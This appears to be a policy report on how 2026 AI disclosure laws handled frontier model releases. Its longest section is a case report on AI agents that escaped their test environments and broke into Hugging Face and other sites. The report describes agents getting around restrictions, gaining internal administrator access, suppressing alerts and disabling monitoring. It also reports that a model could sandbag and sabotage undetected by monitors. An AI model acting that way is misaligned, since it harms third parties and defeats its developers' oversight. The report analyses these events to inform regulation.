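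A small organisation was able to spot a possible breach within a week using public documents, which is one of the things lawmakers hoped for. But OpenAI is not known to have changed anything about the release as a result, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The episode may also have encouraged other developers to underrate their models, because OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by publishing a "high" rating and would have escaped it by rating the same model one step lower.

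### Claude Mythos Preview: restraint that no published rule required

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of about 245 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

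Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Mythos Preview's cyber skills as the main reason for withholding the model. In tests, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability that could serve attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to the voluntary framework whose revisions Zhu traced. Anthropic ran some of its tests under a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, but its account of the decision doesn't cite that document or any law as a reason.

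Anthropic's conclusions under its Responsible Scaling Policy would have supported a wider release. The company judged overall catastrophic risk to be low, and expected the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to stay low even if everyone could use the model. A court enforcing the policy as written would have had no ground for stopping a general release, so Anthropic limited the release for some other reason.

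California's law may have required the system card itself. The partners were using Mythos Preview to secure their own software, not mainly to evaluate the model, so giving them access probably counted as deployment under the law. But Anthropic had published long system cards for years before any state required them, and this one contains far more than the law requires.

Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the public learned of it from the card. Early signs during training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before wide internal use. It wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. California required no public report during those six weeks, and any summary of internal risks that the state received was confidential.

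Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, covers part of that period. Staff used the model heavily to write code and generate data, often with little supervision. Anthropic rated the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. These admissions are useful, but Anthropic published them after it had made the relevant decision about internal use.

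Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version and asked internal and external reviewers who could see the full text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Three days after publication, it corrected an error that readers outside the company could hardly have discovered. Its description of one safety exercise had said that testers attacked a whole monitoring system, when they had attacked one key component.

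The restriction was fairly short for models of this class. Faegre Drinker's law firm briefing, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme on 2 June. On 9 June, nine weeks after the card, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra cyber and biological safeguards, for broader use. It had in effect staged its release. In Landolt and colleagues' model, a laboratory that cares about defenders chooses a period of early access without any legal pressure. A company might also choose one to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. These motives can explain the Mythos decision without the disclosure laws, although the laws may have contributed.

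Three days after the June launch, the federal government reversed a release. Faegre Drinker reports Anthropic's account that an export-control directive required it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that this did not justify the order because other public models could find the same minor flaws. The government used a power to restrict access that none of the state disclosure laws contains.

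### GPT-6 Astra: a delay with several possible causes

OpenAI's release of Astra came closest to showing a published framework in use. The order of events matters because a serious security incident occurred partway through.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June and July | OpenAI releases a preview of GPT-5.6 and then the full model |
| July | Models that OpenAI is testing break into Hugging Face; OpenAI then pauses some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks |
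| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and calls its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

Critical, the top rating in the Preparedness Framework, means that a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The rating calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested those safeguards.

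OpenAI may have delayed Astra to comply with its public framework, but the break-in explains the delay at least as well. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the incident and says it used the time to harden its training systems. It would have had strong reasons to do that without any framework, because its models had just damaged another company and exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. OpenAI also gives no original launch date for Astra, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was or how much of it each cause explains.

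In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later.

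OpenAI also disclosed unfavourable findings about the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors. The company added automatic monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates other software, and said that this took significant computing power. Readers therefore learned at launch that OpenAI relied on monitoring as a second line of defence and that the new model was harder to monitor.

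The public did get one earlier warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the company's suspicion about Astra 27 days before the launch, on the morning after the company reached it. OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with security experts. No American law required the announcement. Ding modelled this kind of public warning, which gives defenders time to prepare but also reveals to rivals that a competitor is ahead. Whether any rival sped up in response is unknown.

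Competition was a consideration. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described OpenAI as racing intensely with Anthropic when it launched GPT-5.6. On one difficult exam for AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5 per cent, just behind Fable 5 with 46.8. A company that close to its main rival loses customers with every week of delay, which makes the weeks OpenAI spent on Astra more notable. Competition may also explain why OpenAI looked for safeguards that would let it release the model instead of shelving it.

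Voluntary federal testing might also have influenced the date. AI governance blogger Alex Goryachev noted that OpenAI had promised in August to test Astra with government agencies and selected safety organisations before wider deployment, but had not named the agencies or given a timetable. If the government had used the full 30 days of access that the June order allows, starting with the August warning, its access would have ended on 6 September, three days after the launch. Neither of OpenAI's September posts mentions a federal review. GPT-5.6 was released before agencies had finished designing the scheme, so any federal testing of that model must have happened under another arrangement.

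If OpenAI followed the European Code of Practice, the Commission's AI Office received a Model Report on Astra around the time of the model's European release. The Commission had gained the power to restrict models a month earlier. OpenAI's posts mention no European condition or objection.

That summer OpenAI found California's law too narrow, though it had lobbied against the law a year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that on 21 August the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout development. These duties would apply while a company builds a model, a stage that the present law covers mostly through the framework and confidential summaries. OpenAI said that its new precautions had brought "great cost and delays to frontier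 research". Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, said the proposed rules would burden smaller competitors more, though he thought they might also be necessary.

### The missing risk tiers

By the time of Astra's release, OpenAI had two safety frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under California's law and the public summary of the one it prepares for the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains in use as the company's own scheme. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sorts models into three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation, where OpenAI considers its methods too immature.

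*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Midas Project's second complaint, that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. The system cards rated the models only under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

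OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. It didn't explicitly promise to publish the tier. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each risk when it decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and that the results go into a report it equates with California's transparency report. The law makes that report public. A court could read these passages together as a promise to publish the outcome, or could find them too vague to enforce.

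The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because tier 3 is defined in almost the same words as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Anyone who compares the two definitions can work out where Astra belongs.

Readers can't do the same for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. A model reaches tier 2 for this risk if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considers that reliable enough for tier 2, because it didn't publish Astra's tier.

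It might not have changed the release, however. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards in the framework but doesn't specify which ones belong to which tier. It rules out deployment only if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, which it sets itself. OpenAI could have put Astra in tier 2 or even tier 3 for loss of control and launched it on the same day without contradicting the framework.

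The new framework may also have made complaints like the one in February harder to win. That complaint rested on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since named the new framework as the document it must legally follow. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so a lawyer could still argue that it must follow both. But the older document contains the more detailed safeguards for high-risk models, while the newer one leaves more to judgement.

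Both complaints came too late to affect the launches they concerned. Press coverage of the second appeared eleven days after Astra's release and about two months after GPT-5.6's. The Midas Project could not have complained much sooner, because it had to wait for each system card to see whether it included the tiers. OpenAI added to the Astra card later in September, but the changelog entries for 22 and 29 September in OpenAI (2026) concern updated alignment tests and a new product.

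California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced no action on either complaint. At the end of September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The formal investigation concerns the July intrusion, alongside broader monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November also centres on the intrusion and relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Officials with limited staff may reasonably put an actual break-in ahead of a missing table. But if they never pursue such omissions, developers will learn that they can leave them uncorrected. Even if a court found one violation for each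 of the three models, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: weights from outside the jurisdiction

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. It published the weights on 4 November.

The precaution made sense for a model that strangers would soon run on their own computers. Most of the safeguards OpenAI added to Astra, such as monitoring, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts and limited access for security work, depend on the company operating the service, so they would not work on a downloaded model. Gaps in a model's knowledge remain after it is downloaded, although a skilled user can train the missing material back in. Moonshot took this precaution without any known demand from an American or European authority, so disclosure rules don't obviously deserve credit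 for it.

Whether those rules covered the model depends first on how much computation was used to train it. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the numbers in the model) that are active at once, and then by the number of word fragments in the training data. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion fragments would come to 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of California's 10^26. A strong, efficiently designed model could therefore fall below both. Unless Moonshot publishes its figures, outsiders can only guess whether its model did.

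California's statute is worded broadly enough to cover a foreign company that makes its model's weights available in the state. If Moonshot's model was above the statute's threshold, the company would have to publish a basic transparency report. If its revenue also made it a large developer, it would have to publish a framework and a summary of its risk assessments, and only then could it face the civil penalty. The attorney general would have to collect that penalty from a company based in China.

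European law reaches further on paper. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that place a model on the European market, and its exemptions for open models don't cover those with systemic risk. If a Moonshot model crossed the systemic-risk threshold, the company would have the same duties as an American developer, and the Commission could use the same powers against it. A withdrawal order could remove official downloads and stop European businesses from offering the model, but it could not delete copies people had already made.

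The voluntary American scheme apparently excludes open models. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, cites reports that the government reviews only some closed models. If so, federal officials get early access to some models that a company could still switch off after release, but not to open models, which nobody can recall.

Moonshot published Kimi's weights twelve days after releasing the model. That was enough time for outside experts to test the model and object, and for an authority with the power to stop a release to ask for a delay. The authority would have needed Moonshot's cooperation, because the company can upload the weights in China and people elsewhere can download them.

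## Case report: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Because the damage came from a test, the event shows how far disclosure duties reach before a company releases anything. California's law had been in force for more than six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Four months later the state sued OpenAI anyway, partly over what the company had told the public about its precautions.

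### How the incidents came to light

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had disclosed a different incident a day earlier, in which another unreleased model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

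The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. That is awkward for a law like California's, which counts its reporting deadline from discovery, because a company that monitors its tests poorly gets more time to report what went wrong.

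Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic's involved three outside organisations. In September, OpenAI confirmed a May incident involving the software platform RubyGems. The platform had suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to another May incident, at a German website.

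Some companies were slow to tell even the people affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an agent had breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, waited a month, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

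The public learned of these incidents from victims, journalists and the developers themselves. California keeps the incident reports it receives confidential and has yet to publish its first yearly totals. According to Xinhua, the state alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third at most. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without a description of each one.

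### The four categories applied

The three state laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena compared the Hugging Face intrusion with those four kinds a few days after OpenAI's announcement. They dismissed the first three because each requires actual harm, and focused on the fourth.

**Access to model weights.** Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and had not affected any other customer-facing models or datasets. This category requires death or injury, and neither has been reported, so it would not apply even if the agents had copied a set of weights.

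Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm from the intrusion as limited and note that nobody was physically injured, so the intrusion fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

**Loss of control** is the best description of what happened in ordinary language, and the state says OpenAI has used much the same words about its own tests. But the legal category again requires death or bodily injury. If a developer lost control of agents that broke into a hundred companies, it would not have to file a report under this category unless someone was physically hurt.

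The category for deception by the model doesn't require harm, but it has three other conditions, and Arnold and Llerena find all of them uncertain.

The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to complete the company's test with stolen information, which might qualify. They might also have just used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In its later lawsuit, the state alleged that OpenAI's models in general try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If the state can show this for the July agents, the condition would be easier to meet.

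The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which seems closer to the law's wording. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke the models into deceiving the company or attacking a real business.

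The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI system that can break into a company unaided is certainly more dangerous than one that can't. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most capability improvements make a model's possible actions more consequential, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

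They also object that these laws require a report only after the developer has concluded that the conditions for reporting are met. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has risen, until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. The developer also has an obvious interest in concluding that the conditions aren't met.

A report would have added little in any case. The laws require not much more than the date and a short summary. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 16 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will not apply to an incident that falls outside the definition.

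California's other disclosure duties suited the event no better. OpenAI owed no transparency report for the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol did have a system card, but OpenAI ran this test without safeguards that protect the public version, and readers can learn little from the card about the risks of running the model that way. The confidential summaries of internal risk might have included the danger of a breakout, but they cover the company's assessments and needn't describe what happened in a particular test. Duties triggered by release or proven harm therefore did not cover an attack on a real company.

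### The hearing in Sacramento

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, reached the same conclusion about reporting. Jonathan Snow of the office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

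This is one agency's reading, and no court has tested it. But other developers can now cite it when they decide whether to report a similar event, and they could reasonably expect the office to agree that a break-in without injury or enormous damage doesn't count.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, raised a broader problem. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said. The state depends on developers to recognise and report incidents themselves. A lack of reports could mean that nothing serious has happened, that the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, or that a company has broken the law. Officials could discuss whether OpenAI owed a report because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and published it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the state might never have learned of the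 incident.

### An inquiry with agreed limits

OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

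They therefore had permission to study the agents' behavior but not the company's, which matters at least as much to a lawmaker. If managers had seen warning signs in May and continued testing, a rule requiring them to stop and report might have prevented the July attack. If nobody had noticed anything, a requirement for better monitoring would have been more useful. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the researchers had done a good job but said their report hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

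OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outside investigators access, since no law required it to. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also choose the dates and the questions, and investigators who insist on more may get nothing. An official with legal powers has a stronger position but may still struggle to get information. California's attorney general says that his subpoenas produced mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

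### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major AI developer to request changes to that law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor such models for potential serious incidents, but it defined these fairly narrowly. The law would cover conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition because the agents reached customers' datasets. The GitHub posting probably doesn't, unless the model also obtained someone's confidential information. OpenAI could argue that the RubyGems case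 doesn't fit either, because it says its systems were only looking for a route to the internet.

An attack on the developer would also be excluded. The state alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents once obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Such an attack can happen without any third party losing information, but it may reveal more than a break-in elsewhere about whether a developer can control its models. OpenAI also requested stronger security, partly to stop models from getting around internal controls, but officials would not necessarily learn when those precautions had failed.

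Arnold and Llerena had proposed a broader test a month earlier. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or that demonstrate a failure of safety or security, even if no one was harmed. Most of the known breakouts would probably qualify. Officials would receive many more reports, some of them unimportant, so Arnold and Llerena would let companies report less urgent events periodically, in aggregated and anonymous form. They would also let an agency adjust the definition as it learned which events mattered.

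OpenAI's motives were open to question. *Business Insider* journalist Pranav Dixit noted that the company could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin was more welcoming, saying that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers and that it helped to hear this from OpenAI. The company had not said whether it would monitor models during training if California left the law unchanged.

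### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. On the front page of the complaint, he cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. A breach of SB 53, which he does not cite there, could in principle support a claim about "unlawful" practices. Four days earlier, several nonprofits had separately sued five AI companies, also under the Unfair Competition Law (the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

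The state relies heavily on OpenAI's statements about safety. According to Bonta, the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments that could contain them. He calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI had removed safeguards for its experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The assurances gave the state grounds to sue that the incident-reporting rule did not, since a company that promises nothing about its tests is much harder to accuse of deceiving people about them.

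This is some of the best evidence so far that published safety commitments can have legal consequences, but no court has yet ruled on any of it. The suit also doesn't show that a legal duty to publish produced OpenAI's statements, since the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks and describing its safeguards for years. The nuisance claim might have gone ahead without the statements, because it concerns the danger to the public and not what the public believed. A duty to publish would matter most for a developer that preferred to keep quiet, because it would create statements the company could be held to.

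Developers could also respond to the suit by promising less. Bonta uses OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it, including its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had warned that companies volunteering information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A rival's lawyers might well advise it to describe its test environments more vaguely and publish fewer incidents. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI is in trouble for the incidents it withheld as well as those it disclosed.

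OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. The other companies' incidents support his first point, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were untrue.

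The financial penalties may be small. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation, though a court might count many more. He also asks the court to make OpenAI stop the practices he challenges and give up its profits from them. An order to stop could constrain how OpenAI tests models that nobody outside the company has used, which would affect its development plans far more directly than a late incident report would.

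### The European Commission and the research exemption

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the European Commission's AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". Fischer and Presta note that the intrusion arguably wasn't one, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

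A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Under Europe's broader definition, officials there had received a report that California didn't require, but the definition did not settle which incidents a developer could leave unreported.

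*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied voluntarily were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

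Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents because both companies were running tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company places something on the market. But the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

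The Commission's reading fits the rules on systemic risk better, because requiring developers to notify the Commission of a very large model well before its release would have little point if duties began only with a sale. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model, if the tested version counts as the same model that customers were using. But the intrusion happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, which could give OpenAI another argument.

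Even if the Commission wins that dispute, its strongest powers suit products better than experiments. Withdrawing a model from the European market has no effect if the developer never released it there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a company can announce that it has shut down the offending model and switch to another. He suggests that regulators check whether companies kept their commitments under the Code, and spell out what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. If the research exemption does cover internal tests, the Commission could penalise a developer for releasing a model carelessly but not for letting it escape during a test before release.

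## Expert and official judgements on whether disclosure is enough

No experiment has tested whether requiring disclosure can stop a dangerous AI release, so lawmakers have had to rely partly on the judgement of experts and officials. They can consider facts that no dataset covers, such as how a particular agency works or how a developer is likely to react to a new rule. But their conclusions also reflect where they work and what they have argued before, so the reasons they give matter more than how many of them agree.

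In California the experts, the companies and the state are closely connected. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) assesses SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which proposed the approach behind the law. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and two worked for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. These ties don't make the report wrong, and few people know the subject well without having them.

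Surveys don't settle the question either. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a survey on 50 safety practices to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 of the experts replied. Almost all agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and admit outside auditors. Notifying a government before deployment had weaker support than most of the other practices. But their questions were about what companies should do, not what the law should require, and the survey is older than all the rules described here. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026) is more recent, but it collects the opinions of one think tank's scholars, so it can't show how common any view is.

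### Disclosure as a first step

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that governments don't yet know what to require. A detailed rule written too early may lock in the wrong tests, while waiting for certainty leaves the public unprotected. Singer and colleagues argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws.

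Singer and colleagues do not claim that disclosure is enough. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and want California to improve its testing capacity and get fuller information about serious incidents. Their argument can be tested against the law's first year. If SB 53 works as they hope, lawmakers should have learned something they needed to know from its disclosures.

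California moved from disclosure to stronger proposals within about a year, but largely on evidence from outside the disclosures. The published frameworks and system cards let outsiders find vague promises and missing risk tiers. But lawmakers changed their minds in 2026 because AI agents broke out of their test environments, and those breakouts came to light outside the law's own channels. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the official page for her new bill, cites dependence on voluntary reports as a reason to change the law.

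Supporters and critics also disagree about how far the present law lets the state verify companies' claims. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to check those claims and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right that the law provides for no routine checks.

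### The argument that disclosure can't stop a release

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. According to the essay, the law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests or forbid the release of a model that fails testing. The essay slightly overstates the last point, because a company's own framework could rule out such a release. Injured people can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on an attorney general with hundreds of other priorities.

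The essay's evidence from other fields is weaker. It notes that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels haven't ended obesity. But disclosure may still have made those problems smaller, as it apparently did with safety problems in American mines. However, a modest reduction in risk may not be enough for a catastrophe that must not happen even once. The essay also gives SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles from a list of 37. That score mostly restates the criticism, since points on the list are given for requirements that a disclosure law leaves out by design.

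California's government has moved towards this position. ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state take over from companies in setting baseline safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). A government has an interest in enlarging its own powers, and the announcement also attacks President Trump's policy. But Newsom signed SB 53 himself, so his criticism of its limits is more persuasive than the same words from an old opponent of the law.

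Some developers now say much the same. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that industry standards "aren't enough on their own", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and for government evaluation of advanced models. A company is more credible when it asks for limits on itself than when it asks for freedom, unless it expects the limits to hurt its competitors more.

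### Fears about innovation and entrenchment

Opponents of stronger powers doubt that officials would use them well. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, also published by AEI, tells AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies instead of handing the problem to politicians. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the voluntary commitment that six companies signed with the White House in September as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

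Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers to apply existing laws within each industry, and says he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Rules for hospitals or banks could make those institutions harder to attack, but they would do little about a model that escapes during its developer's tests, before any hospital or bank has bought it.

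Lorica's question about definitions is harder to answer. Several proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. He asks whether the term covers a programming agent that improves part of a training system, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Developers already use agents for much of this work. If the law doesn't define the term clearly, an official could forbid ordinary engineering or fail to forbid anything.

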